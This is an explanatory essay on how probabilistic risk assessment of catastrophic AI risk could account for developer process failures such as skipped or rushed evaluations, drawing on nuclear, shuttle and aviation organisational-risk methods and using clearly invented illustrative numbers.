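# Developer process failures in quantitative estimates of catastrophic risk from frontier AI

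## What a risk model contains and what a process failure is

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complicated system is to cause serious harm. An analyst breaks an accident into events, gives each event a probability, and combines the probabilities into an estimate of total risk. Engineers developed the method for spacecraft and nuclear reactors. Several research groups now want to apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available. In that setting, the accident might be a biological attack planned with a model's help, or a developer losing control of a model.

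Any estimate of catastrophic risk from a frontier AI model depends on work that the developer is supposed to do, such as testing the model and maintaining safeguards. Developers have deadlines and competitors, and they sometimes skip a test, cut it short, disregard its result or relax the standard the model had to meet. Nuclear engineers have argued for decades over whether and how a risk estimate should include the chance of such failures, and AI developers and regulators now face the same question.

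### How a risk model produces a number

According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Terms for Inclusion in RIDM Desktop Glossary*, a complete statement of risk covers what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. For common accidents, records can supply these without a model. Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and roughly one in 300 killed someone, which gives 50,000 deaths a year. But by the mid-1970s, commercial reactors of the usual American type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, so analysts had to estimate the probability of one by combining the probabilities of smaller events that do happen, such as a stuck valve or a failed generator.

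Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the Atomic Energy Commission originally sponsored. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale application of event trees and fault trees, the two diagrams that still define the field.

An event tree starts from one thing going wrong and moves forward in time, branching at each safety system according to whether that system works or fails. Rasmussen's team illustrated it with a large pipe break, where the outcome depends on electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactive material from the air, and the containment building. Four systems with two outcomes each give 16 possible sequences. But none of the other systems can run without power, so the analysts could remove the impossible sequences, about half of the 16.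 Where the events are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities along its path.

Often the events are not independent, and the analyst then needs conditional probabilities, which give the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, emergency cooling may fail more or less often depending on whether the containment sprays are running. The NRC report recounts that earlier reliability studies had tended to produce failure probabilities far lower than the failure rates seen in practice. Its team spent much of its effort on dependencies to avoid the same result.

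A three-step chain with invented numbers shows the arithmetic for an AI model. Let $A$ be the event that the model can give decisive help with a catastrophic attack, $B$ that the developer's evaluation misses this, and $C$ that someone then gets past the remaining safeguards and carries out the attack. The total is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B),$$

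where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose $P(A)$ is 0.1, the evaluation misses one dangerous model in five, and the last step has a probability of 0.05. Then the total is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

This is an estimate of technical risk, the risk that remains when every planned check and safeguard is used as the developer intended. The one-in-five figure assumes that someone ran the evaluation. The calculation also leaves out the case where the evaluation catches the danger, because the analyst assumed the developer would then hold the model back.

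In a reactor study, a figure like one in five often comes from a fault tree. The analyst begins with a failure, called the top event, and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. Rasmussen's team used the example of power to the safety systems, which needs both alternating and direct current, so losing either one is enough to lose power. If each supply fails with probability 0.001, the probability of losing power is very nearly the sum, 0.002. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together. For example, alternating current is lost only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail. The analyst stops at events small enough for failure data to exist. These are the basic events, the smallest events in the risk model that have their own probabilities.

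The team multiplied and added probabilities across thousands of such paths to estimate a core melt probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the hundred reactors it expected by 1980. The ranges on its component failure rates were mostly a factor of 10 or 100 wide. The executive summary nonetheless gave the final accident probabilities to within a factor of about five either way, a narrow range for accidents that had never happened.

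Critics said so at the time. In 1977 the NRC appointed an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis, whose committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's soothing tone. The Commission then disowned the summary, according to the agency's historian in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his committee had no reason to think that Rasmussen's group had put the risk too high or too low, but was sure that the group had greatly understated its uncertainty. Two months after the Commission's decision, when the method seemed finished, the accident at Three Mile Island occurred. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the 1975 study had identified as significant contributors to meltdown risk. The study had therefore been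 useful in finding routes to an accident, even though its headline number was much less certain than it was presented to be.

PRA is harder to apply to AI than it was to reactors. The classical method requires analysts to list failure modes in advance, and Jackson and colleagues consider it a poor fit for language models in open-ended settings unless it is substantially adapted. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) therefore ask assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

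### From training to release

Most developers take a frontier model through roughly the same stages, though the stages overlap and their order varies. In training, the developer fits the model to a very large body of data and then tunes its behaviour. Internal use often begins as soon as some version works well enough. Employees, and sometimes the company's own automated agents, use it for code and research. During evaluation, staff or outside testers measure whether the model could, for instance, help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network.

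In the review, a committee or a senior executive compares the results with the release standard, the conditions that the developer says a model must meet. The developer usually sets out these conditions in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds when it finds them. The developer then releases the model with safeguards, such as request filters and account monitoring, which someone has to keep running.

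A process failure is a developer's failure to carry out, or keep in force, a step meant to limit risk. It can happen at any of these stages. For example, training may run past the point where a test was scheduled. A model that can damage its developer's own systems could do so as soon as it is used internally, so an evaluation that finishes the day before launch comes too late to prevent that damage. Internal use is easy to overlook because most people think the danger starts at release. The table sorts process failures into five kinds, each with a made-up example.

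| Kind of process failure | Example | Where it can occur |
|---|---|---|
| A check skipped or cut short | Testers get three days for an evaluation planned to take three weeks. | Training, internal use, evaluation |
| A check carried out wrongly | Testers run the evaluation on an early version and report the result as covering the final one. | Evaluation |
| A warning ignored | An evaluator reports a dangerous capability, and the launch goes ahead with no reply to the report. | Internal use, review |
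| A release standard broken | The safety framework requires a safeguard before release, and the developer releases the model without it. | Release |
| A release standard openly lowered | The developer publishes a new framework without that requirement, then releases the model. | Before or during review |

In the invented chain from earlier, if the developer skips the evaluation, the chance of missing a dangerous model rises from 0.2 to 1, and the total risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The total risk is also 1 in 200 if the testers catch four dangerous models in five but the developer ignores their warnings and releases the models anyway, with the other safeguards unchanged.

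When a competent team runs the best available test exactly as planned and still misses something, the miss counts as technical risk rather than a process failure. The line between such a miss and a check carried out wrongly is blurry, because it depends on what a competent team should have known at the time. The kinds of process failure also overlap. A shortened evaluation also violates the release standard if the framework required the full version, so anyone counting process failures has to decide whether that is one failure or two.

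### When the developer changes the rule

An openly lowered standard is harder to classify as a process failure than the other cases in this set. In those cases, somebody falls short of a plan or a rule, and an auditor with the right documents could in principle find the gap. But when a developer amends its framework and then follows the amended text, the auditor finds full compliance. The change may even be a good one, because early standards were guesses, and better evidence can show that a requirement was pointless or that another safeguard does the same job with fewer resources.

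Removing a protective step from the framework belongs on the list because the definition covers failing to keep such a step in force, and because a model's danger does not depend on whether the developer complied with its framework. Suppose the framework required two evaluations, each of which independently misses one dangerous model in five. Both would miss with probability 0.04, and the total for the chain would be 1 in 5,000. If the developer deletes the second evaluation from the framework, the total rises back to 1 in 1,000, five times higher, even though the developer has not breached the framework.

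A policy change also creates a problem for estimates made before it. Once the new text is public, an analyst can redo the calculation with one evaluation instead of two, because the change is then known. But a figure calculated in January for the coming year assumes that January's standard will hold until December, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a whole safety assessment may become invalid when its assumptions about mitigations fail. The analyst therefore has to either include some probability that the developer will change the standard or say that the figure applies only while the policy is in force.

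### The event and the condition behind it

A skipped evaluation is an event, with a date and usually someone who decided on it. The launch deadline that made skipping it attractive is an organisational factor, meaning a condition such as schedule pressure, staffing or incentives that makes process failures more or less likely. People often treat the two as the same thing ("the failure was the culture"), which causes problems in a risk model because they would enter the calculation in different ways. A skipped evaluation could be a basic event, while schedule pressure would change the conditional probability of that event and quite possibly of several others. Schedule pressure doesn't settle whether a failure occurs, since a rushed company can still complete every test and carelessness can spoil a test even when there is no rush.

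Nuclear PRA dealt with the events much earlier than with the conditions. The 1975 fault trees included mistakes by operators and maintenance crews, which in many cases contributed more to system failure than the hardware did, according to the NRC report. The fault trees did not explain why one plant's crew might make more mistakes than another's. *Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical systems* describes organisational factors as the "deeper, more fundamental causes" of accidents and reports limited progress on techniques for modelling them.

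Specialists have debated since the 1980s whether to include organisational factors in probabilistic risk assessment, according to *A Discourse on the Incorporation of Organizational Factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Pence and Mohaghegh, 2020). The question was still open in 2019, when *Organizational Factors in PRA* (Peters, Morrow and colleagues) listed these factors as a long-recognised gap. The paper uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for the resulting worry that a risk model leaves out something that matters.

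### Inside the model, beside it, or outside quantification

Rasmussen's team had to make this kind of choice several times and did not always make it the same way. It included operator errors in the fault trees and assigned them probabilities. For design quality, the team had assumed in its component failure rates that the equipment met its specifications, so it commissioned a separate review of selected components and adjusted the rates where the review found deficiencies. The team also expected reactor safety to keep improving, but wrote that this depended strongly on competent, well-supported regulation and research, and did not quantify that condition. It assigned no probability to sabotage because it could find no convincing way to estimate one.

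For AI developers, one answer is to include process failures in the risk model. The chance that the evaluation never happens, or that nobody acts on it, becomes another probability in the chain, and the 1 in 1,000 estimate changes accordingly. The web page *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, which introduces the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, takes this approach to safeguards in general, describing a robust method as one that estimates the likelihood that a mitigation fails and accounts for it.

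Someone who doubts that likelihood can leave the 1 in 1,000 unchanged, label it as technical risk, and report what is known about the developer as a separate input to the decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary has a loosely similar category, "non-PRA risk information", which includes operational experience and engineering judgement, although the definition doesn't mention organisational factors.

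The remaining answer is to leave organisational failure unquantified. The natural tool for this is system-theoretic hazard analysis, a family of methods for finding unsafe control and missing feedback across a whole organisation without assigning probabilities. If a developer skipped an evaluation, an analyst using these methods would ask who had the authority to stop the release, what information that person received, and why the release went ahead.

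## The case for putting the organisation inside the risk model

A risk estimate that assumes perfect procedure describes a better-run company than the actual developer. In real organisations, technicians leave for better pay and managers have promised a launch date. Engineers who want these conditions included in the model argue that they change the chance of an accident, just as a worn valve does.

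Pence and Mohaghegh, who trace the debate to the 1980s, divide it into four questions:

1. How much do organisational factors contribute to accidents and incidents?
2. How much does it matter for the quality of a risk assessment that PRA should include them explicitly?
3. What theory of organisations does an explicit model need?
4. What modelling methods does it need?

An explicit model represents how the organisation works as a set of linked variables. Without one, any effect of the organisation is hidden in the failure data. Pence and Mohaghegh left all four questions open in 2020, although both build explicit models.

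### How much organisations contribute to accidents

Much of the support for this position comes from counts of past events. *Theorizing and Quantifying Organizational and Social Factors in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Pence, 2020), a dissertation that reprints the four-question article, collects several from the nuclear industry. In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, reviewed 180 reports of significant events and classed 92% of the root causes as human-related. Most of these began in maintenance work or bad management decisions. In 2002 researchers working with the NRC reviewed 48 of the more dangerous events at American reactors between 1992 and 1997, and found human error among the root causes of 37. In the 23 of those that they quantified, human error accounted on average for 62% of the change in risk.

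Pence, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Monitoring Organizational Safety Indicators by Integrating Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency attributes 80% of significant events at nuclear plants to human error, and 70% of those errors to organisational weaknesses. Multiplying the two figures attributes 56% of all significant events to organisational weaknesses.

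Percentages like these are weaker evidence than they look. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* rejects a very similar figure, the "80–20 rule", which a study of shipping risk in Prince William Sound, Alaska, had assumed at the outset. Investigators can trace almost any failure to a human decision if they go back far enough. If a 1,000-year wave topples a platform built to survive a 500-year wave, they can attribute the failure to bad luck or to whoever chose the 500-year standard. The share blamed on people therefore depends on where investigators stop, and varies a lot between systems.

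Managers also can't use the counts to decide what to fix. The 2002 review ranked human errors by their effect on risk but didn't rank the training, staffing or deadlines behind them. In 2014, an NRC study found no statistically significant correlation between accident and incident rates at American plants and surveys of safety climate, which is employees' shared sense of how much safety matters where they work. Pence concludes that organisations clearly contribute to accidents, but that existing studies can't establish how much. He thinks an explicit model is the way to find out, because analysts can only rank the causes their model includes.

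### System-Action-Management

In the 1990s, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford and Dean Murphy developed a risk model that includes the organisation. It is called SAM, for System-Action-Management, and the analyst works through the three in that order. In *The SAM Framework*, Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996) object that classical probabilistic risk analysis concentrates on the physical system and misses the causes of human error.

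The National Academies illustrate the method with a ship that loses propulsion and runs aground. The analyst begins with an ordinary PRA of the physical system, estimating how likely the engines are to fail, how likely the crew is to control the drift if they do, how likely the ship is to ground if the crew can't, and how much oil would escape through a hole of a given size. Some of these probabilities depend on the ship's speed, the wave height and where the engines stopped.

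The analyst then asks which human actions change those probabilities. Engines fail more often after bad maintenance, and a skilled captain is more likely to bring a drifting ship under control. So the analyst estimates the probability of engine failure separately for good and bad maintenance, and the probability of grounding for different levels of skill. Management is at the top of the diagram because it sets the time and money available for maintenance and decides whom to hire. Each management condition affects the probability of an accident by changing the probability of the actions below it.

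In symbols, with $M$ for the management condition and $A$ for the action,

$$P(\text{loss} \mid M) = \sum_{A} P(\text{loss} \mid A) \times P(A \mid M).$$

The sum covers every action in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship runs aground on 1 in 10,000 voyages after good maintenance and 1 in 1,000 after bad maintenance. Maintenance is bad a tenth of the time with an adequate budget and half the time with a tight one. The chance of grounding is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019 under the adequate budget and 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00055 under the tight one. Cutting the budget nearly triples the risk, even though the engine's design is the same.

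The formula assumes that management affects the loss only through the listed actions. If a tight budget also leads the owner to buy older engines, the model needs another arrow for that, or it will understate the budget's effect.

The harder problem is finding values for $P(A \mid M)$. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi reports in her doctoral dissertation, *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis* (2007), that the earlier work of Murphy and Paté-Cornell took its conditional probabilities from expert judgement. SAM partly replaces this with theories of how people behave. Depending on the decision, the analyst may assume that employees weigh all their options, settle for one that is good enough, or follow a rule. A further model covers how well they carry out routine skilled work. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi doubts that people in organisations act this way. She thinks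 ingrained patterns of behaviour and the surrounding culture shape what employees do more than rational choice or written policy does. If she is right, the sum is still valid, but the probabilities in it may be wrong.

### The shuttle's heat shield

Paté-Cornell and Murphy developed and used the approach in studies of the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the heat shield of NASA's space shuttle, and the risks to patients under anaesthesia. The heat shield consisted of tiles glued to the orbiter's aluminium skin. If a tile came off, the heat of re-entry could melt the skin beneath it.

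Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, recounts how she began work on the shuttle in 1988, after the Challenger disaster, and chose the tiles because NASA safety staff and astronauts were worried about them. With her student Paul Fischbeck, she used the records of the first 33 flights. Their model, as *Interfaces* readers met it in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, divides the orbiter's surface into zones and chains together four probabilities for each zone:

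1. A tile comes off, because debris hits it or because the bond was poor.
2. The tiles next to it come off too.
3. The heat burns through the skin, given the size of the gap.
4. A critical system beneath the skin fails.

The analysts estimated the risk of losing the shuttle and crew through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, roughly a tenth of the shuttle's total accident risk. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the tile risk. NASA's procedures called for a detailed inspection of only 10% of the tiles before each flight, so the technicians had an immediate use for a map showing which tiles to inspect first.

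While gathering material for the model, Paté-Cornell had visited Kennedy Space Center to learn what affected the tiles' ability to withstand debris hits and other loads. Technicians there told her that maintenance had revealed a few very poorly bonded tiles. She also found that tile technicians earned a bit less than machinists and other technicians, so experienced ones tended to move to other jobs. Those who stayed were under heavy pressure to finish quickly for the next flight. At least one had taken to spitting in the glue to make it set faster, which could weaken the bond later. A badly bonded tile could still pass the standard pull test. She judged that most of the risk came from potential human error, which in many cases was a direct result of management decisions.

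The shuttle study is good evidence that analysing the organisation can uncover causes of risk and ways to reduce it. A purely physical model would have treated weak bonds as a property of the tiles, and nobody would have thought of raising wages, which NASA later did. The study is weaker evidence that anyone can quantify management's share of the risk. The 1 in 1,000 estimate covers tile failure from all causes, and Paté-Cornell uses pay and deadlines to explain the risk without giving them separate probabilities.

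NASA also contested the number. A contractor redid the analysis by counting tiles lost in flight instead of weakly bonded tiles. Only one tile had come off in the first 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more came off, it went back up to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell argues that tile losses were too rare for useful statistics, while weak bonds gave evidence of reduced strength before any tile was lost. This is one of the better arguments for modelling process failures, because they happen much more often than the accidents they lead to and people can find them beforehand.

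In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after debris had struck its left wing at take-off. The 1990 report had identified the hazard of damage from debris shed by the external tank, and the day after the accident NASA had to ask Paté-Cornell for a copy because it had lost its own. But the report had not predicted this particular accident, since the debris seems to have first struck the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's edge, which she had generally not studied.

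The anaesthesia study shows the three levels more clearly. Paté-Cornell's group used an Australian database of anonymous reports by anaesthetists to estimate the frequency of events that can start an accident. For example, they estimated that the breathing circuit disconnects in about 7 operations in 10,000, assuming that anaesthetists reported one such event in ten. The model then connects the patient's risk to the state of the anaesthetist, such as extreme fatigue, and connects fatigue to management rules, such as limits on hours on duty. A hospital could use it to estimate how shorter shifts would affect patients' risk. The result would depend partly on the assumed reporting rate, because a rate of one in five would halve the estimated frequency.

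### The omega factor

A different method leaves the existing fault trees alone and changes the failure rates inside them. Ali Mosleh of the University of Maryland developed it with colleagues in the 1990s. They divide a component's failure rate into an inherent part, which comes from causes beyond the control of the organisation running the system, and a part due to organisational factors. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi defines omega as the ratio of the organisational part to the inherent part:

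$$\omega = \frac{\lambda_{\text{org}}}{\lambda_{\text{inh}}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda_{\text{total}} = \lambda_{\text{inh}} + \lambda_{\text{org}} = \lambda_{\text{inh}}(1 + \omega).$$

An omega of zero means the organisation adds no failures. With an omega of 0.5, a pump with an inherent rate of one failure in ten years will fail 1.5 times in ten years on average, and the organisation causes a third of those failures.

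To estimate omega, the analyst models the organisation's positions, departments, responsibilities and ways of working. The model yields the probability that organisational factors have harmed a worker's performance, which the analyst converts into a value of omega using one of several possible rules. *Incorporating organizational factors into probabilistic safety assessment of nuclear power plants* (Galán, Mosleh and Izquierdo, 2007) uses a Bayesian network as the organisational model. This is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another. Each node has conditional probabilities, such as the chance of poor work given poor training, so a change in one variable alters the probabilities of everything that depends on it.

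The main advantage is that a single omega can affect many components at once. Suppose the same department maintains two backup pumps, and its omega is 0.5 for both. Each pump's chance of being out of action rises by a factor of about 1.5, and the chance that both are out rises by a factor of about 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5). The pumps still fail independently in this example. Mosleh and his co-author distinguished this from the more familiar case in which one faulty procedure disables both pumps together. A badly run organisation can cause either problem, and an analyst who looks only for simultaneous failures will miss the general rise in both pumps' failure rates.

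It is often unclear how much of a failure rate comes from the equipment and how much from the organisation using it. If a seal wears out early, it may have been badly made by the manufacturer or badly fitted by the crew, and Pence cites earlier work warning that investigators find it hard to apportion the blame afterwards. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi also complains that the method concentrates on formal relationships and effectively ignores the informal network through which much of an organisation's work gets done. A department could therefore receive a low omega because its organisation chart looks excellent, even if everyone in it has learned to ignore the manual.

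### SoTeRiA

Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi, who usually publishes as Mohaghegh, wanted a theory of how organisations produce accidents before anyone tried to quantify them. Without agreed principles, she wrote, "all models look equally good, or equally poor". Supervised by Mosleh and funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, she proposed thirteen principles for such models and a framework based on them, Socio-Technical Risk Analysis (SoTeRiA).

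Her worked example is aircraft maintenance. Safety culture, meaning the values and assumptions that people in the company share, influences its safety practices, such as how it trains mechanics and writes procedures. These practices affect the maintenance work both directly and through the safety climate in the workshop, which influences how individual mechanics think and behave. The quality of the work determines whether the aircraft is fit to fly, and this changes the probabilities of basic events in an ordinary model of an aircraft accident. The example also includes financial stress, which can change the practices, and audits by the regulator.

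A Bayesian network can represent the uncertain links in this chain, but its arrows can't form a loop, and organisations have many feedback loops. For example, cutting maintenance may cause delays, and the money lost may lead to further cuts. To model these loops, she added system dynamics, which simulates how quantities such as workload or financial stress affect one another over time, often after a delay. Her hybrid joins both techniques to fault trees and a form of event diagram, so it can trace how a change in company finances affects the probability of an accident.

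The delays matter because a company that cuts corners may see no change in its culture for some time, and by then a good deal of harm may be on the way. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi describes an earlier system dynamics model of the Westray coal mine disaster in Canada, in which the incident rate rose rapidly once production took priority over safety, while managers' and miners' commitment to safety changed only slowly. That model had no detailed account of the physical system, so nobody could have used it to calculate the probability of an explosion. SoTeRiA is meant to connect this kind of organisational model to a model of the physical system.

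Some proponents think this is too much theory. They would rather use a short list of organisational conditions, such as the quality of training, and adjust the probability of human error for each one. Human reliability analysts already do something similar. Pence objects that the adjustments rest too heavily on expert opinion and that the lists treat conditions separately when the same management influences all of them. His objection is reasonable, but the detailed version needs many more numbers, most of which also have to come from somebody's judgement.

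*Data-Theoretic Methodology and Computational Platform to Quantify Human Error* (Mohaghegh and Pence, 2018) shows what filling in a small part of the framework involves. In 2014 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had judged one nuclear plant's training programme risky. PRA had no variable for training, so nobody could say how this affected the risk of an accident. Mohaghegh and Pence made training quality the target of a Bayesian network and collected articles, regulations and industry standards about its causes, such as the programme's design and the instructors' knowledge. For each arrow in the network, they found statements in this literature about the connection and rated each statement on the strength of the link it supported, the credibility of its source and the analyst's confidence. They combined the ratings into conditional probabilities, then updated the result with data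 from a plant.

In the network, the probability of poor training quality was 0.0296, or about 3%. The researchers then recalculated it with each factor in turn set to perfect. Perfect programme design reduced this probability by about 27%, perfect training procedures by 26% and perfect instructor performance by 22%, so a manager with money for one improvement would probably start with the design. However, the example does not show how much any of these improvements would reduce the chance of reactor damage.

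The plant data gave a figure of 0.00023, more than a hundred times lower than the one from the literature. Combining the two gave a median of 0.0039. Pence later text-mined event reports from the whole American industry and arrived at about 7 in 10 million. These methods don't count quite the same thing, so some disagreement is expected, but a range this wide makes the absolute level close to useless. The ranking of the factors could still be right if the error affects them all about equally, which would be enough to decide what to fix but not to estimate total catastrophic risk.

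### An AI developer in the same form

The inventors of these methods were thinking of ships, shuttles, reactors and airlines, but the structure transfers to an AI developer fairly easily. Consider this chain:

schedule pressure → shortened evaluation → undetected capability → release without safeguards

An analyst could define the management condition, schedule pressure, by something observable, such as the number of weeks between the end of training and the promised launch, and estimate how likely testers are to cut the evaluation short at each level. The next arrow is technical and represents how much more likely a short evaluation is than a full one to miss a model's real ability to help someone make a pathogen. Testers with less time try fewer ways of getting the model to show what it can do, so they may report an ability as absent when it was only hard to bring out.

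The last arrow depends on the developer's own rules. Many release standards may require extra safeguards only for models with a dangerous capability. A developer that has missed the capability would release the model without those safeguards and sincerely believe it had complied. In omega's terms, misses that would occur even in a full, competent evaluation are the inherent part and count as technical risk, while the additional misses caused by rushing are the organisational part.

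The real diagram would need more arrows, because the same deadline leaves engineers less time to build safeguards and makes launch reviewers less willing to delay, so several protections can weaken together. It would also need a path in which the evaluation finds the danger and managers release the model anyway. System dynamics would add what happens between launches. If managers shorten an evaluation and nothing bad happens, they may decide that the full version was never needed and plan for the short one next time.

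Suppose two developers have identical models and identical written plans for testing them, but one nearly always finishes its tests and the other often doesn't. An estimate of technical risk would be the same for both, although the second developer is clearly more likely to release something dangerous. An estimate of the risk that the public actually faces has to include this difference. This is the strongest argument for putting the organisation inside the risk model, and it doesn't depend on any of the percentages from the nuclear industry.

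Pence and colleagues make the same case for nuclear plants in more practical terms. Without organisational factors, they argue, PRA can't assess the risk from a particular organisational weakness or trace a failure back to its organisational cause, and it may underestimate the risk from human error. An AI developer with the chain above could at least ask how much another two weeks of testing would reduce the risk, which isn't possible with an estimate that assumes the testing happens.

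### Whether more causes make a better estimate

A model can explain accidents in more detail without predicting them any better. Pence takes one version of this objection from a 2002 workshop report by the US Electric Power Research Institute, which observed that most PRAs already include some organisational factors, mostly without naming them. For example, a pump's estimated failure rate comes from data on pumps that real crews maintained, some of them badly. Adding a variable for maintenance quality would then show where the failures come from but leave the total unchanged, or inflate it by counting the same failures twice.

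The proponents' best reply is that a historical failure rate reflects the organisation as it was when the failures occurred. If a plant cuts its maintenance budget in January, the rate stays the same until enough pumps have failed to change it, whereas an explicit model can include the cut as soon as the analyst enters the new budget. The workshop report itself lists this as an advantage of explicit models. Much of the data also comes from the industry as a whole, so it doesn't show how a well-run plant differs from its neighbour. Pence adds that bad maintenance can make several backups fail together, and that past data provides little information about failure mechanisms that have not yet caused a failure.

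All of this shows that an explicit model could be more accurate, but not that it is. Pence acknowledges this, and writes that to settle the second of the four questions, researchers would have to estimate the risk of the same scenario with a standard PRA and with one that includes the main organisational factors, then compare the two. In 2020 that was still a proposal. The comparison would only show how far the estimates differ, so researchers would also need a record of what happened afterwards to learn which was closer to the truth.

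The objection about existing data is much weaker for AI developers, because they have no long operating history whose numbers already include the effect of rushed testing. An analyst who assumes a complete evaluation has left out incomplete ones altogether, so adding them can't count them twice. But the lack of history also makes the explicit model harder to fill in, because someone has to supply a probability for every step from schedule pressure onwards. If those probabilities are guesses, a longer chain may only make the guesswork harder to see.

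Engineers had trouble measuring organisational factors even in industries with decades of records. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi found in 2007 that none of the existing quantitative frameworks adequately explained how to measure the organisational factors it included. In 2014, Pence and colleagues wrote that the only safety data about whole organisations came from surveys of safety climate, the same kind that the NRC failed to connect with accident rates. An AI developer could collect better data by recording each evaluation's planned and actual length, and what later testing showed it had missed. With enough of these records, an analyst could check whether schedule pressure predicts missed dangers before adding it to the model.

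## The case for treating the organisation as a separate input

Until such records exist, an analyst can leave the organisation out of the calculation and still describe it to the decision-maker. Supporters of this approach can accept that a rushed developer is more dangerous than a careful one, but they doubt that anyone can defensibly quantify the difference, and they worry that a poor guess about the developer would spoil an otherwise decent estimate.

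### A condition, an adjustment or an audit

The analyst can state a condition under which the estimate holds, adjust the final number, or give the decision-maker an audit of the developer to weigh alongside the estimate.

A stated condition takes the least work. The analyst reports the invented risk of 1 in 1,000 from the earlier chain and adds "if the developer runs the evaluation as planned". Let $L$ be the loss and $D$ the event that the developer carries out its planned steps. The full calculation would be

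$$P(L) = P(L \mid D) \times P(D) + P(L \mid \text{not } D) \times P(\text{not } D).$$

The analyst reports $P(L \mid D)$ and leaves the reader to estimate $P(D)$. Also reporting $P(L \mid \text{not } D)$, which was 1 in 200 when the developer skipped the evaluation, helps the reader calculate $P(L)$. A reader who expects this developer to skip one evaluation in four would get 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.005 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

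A condition can get lost when people quote the number without it, and writing it down doesn't make anyone check it. Jackson and colleagues report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts at their workshop wanted a system for tracking the assumptions behind each parameter and the evidence for each assumption. This would help the people maintaining a risk model see which assumptions new information had overturned. The paper's examples concern how often attackers try, how much skill they need, how well defences work and how much AI helps, but the system could also track the assumption that the developer ran its tests.

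The analyst can go further and adjust the final number, for example by multiplying the finished technical estimate by three for a developer with a poor record. The omega factor, by contrast, changes the failure rates of individual components before the analyst combines them. Adjusting the total is quicker, but the right multiplier depends on what the total contains.

Suppose two AI models each have a catastrophic risk of 0.002, a figure invented for illustration. For the first, half the risk comes from misuse that an evaluation might have prevented and half from theft of the model. Skipping the evaluation multiplies the misuse risk by five, so the total rises from 0.002 to 0.006. For the second, misuse accounts for only 0.0001 of the risk, so the same fivefold increase raises the total from 0.002 to 0.0024. The same process failure therefore multiplies the total by 3 in one case and 1.2 in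 the other, and the analyst can't calculate either multiplier without returning to the risk model to see how much of the total comes from misuse.

A discount for good behaviour has a similar problem. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on research into safety in other industries, the elements of a safety culture don't have "predictable risk-reduction effects". A multiplier could still serve as a crude safety margin, as long as nobody treats it as a measurement.

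With a parallel audit, the decision-maker receives the technical estimate and a second document about the developer. The audit might record that testers got three days instead of three weeks, or that a warning went unanswered. American nuclear regulation already combines different kinds of evidence in this way. Ghosh and Apostolakis, in *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2005), explain that its decisions are "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". Regulators still rely partly on safety margins and several layers of protection because they know risk assessments are uncertain and incomplete.

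An audit records details that a multiplier would lose, but it doesn't specify how to weigh them. That weighing went badly at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in the United States. In late 2001 the NRC suspected leaks and was preparing to order the plant to shut down by December for a full inspection. The operator supplied more information and won a delay until February. Inspectors then found that leaking boric acid had eaten away about 70 pounds of steel from the reactor vessel's head, leaving only a thin stainless steel liner to hold the pressure in places.

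Warning signs had appeared for years, such as clogged air filters and deposits that crews couldn't fully clean off the head, but nobody had connected them. The later investigation also found that the plant's bonus scheme rewarded senior managers more for production than for safety. An audit could have collected all of this evidence, but it would have helped only if someone with the power to close the plant had given its findings more weight than the operator's reassurances.

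### Where current AI risk models place the developer

The most detailed recent models of AI risk mainly follow the attacker. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that the attack succeeds and the damage if it does.
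3. Estimate these values for a world without useful AI, mostly from historical records.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually scores on standard sets of test tasks, called benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values from the experts' ranges many times to get a distribution of yearly damage.

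As an invented example, if 100 criminal groups each made 5 attempts a year, and each attempt had a 2% chance of causing $1 million of damage, the expected damage would be $10 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage would be $30 million a year.

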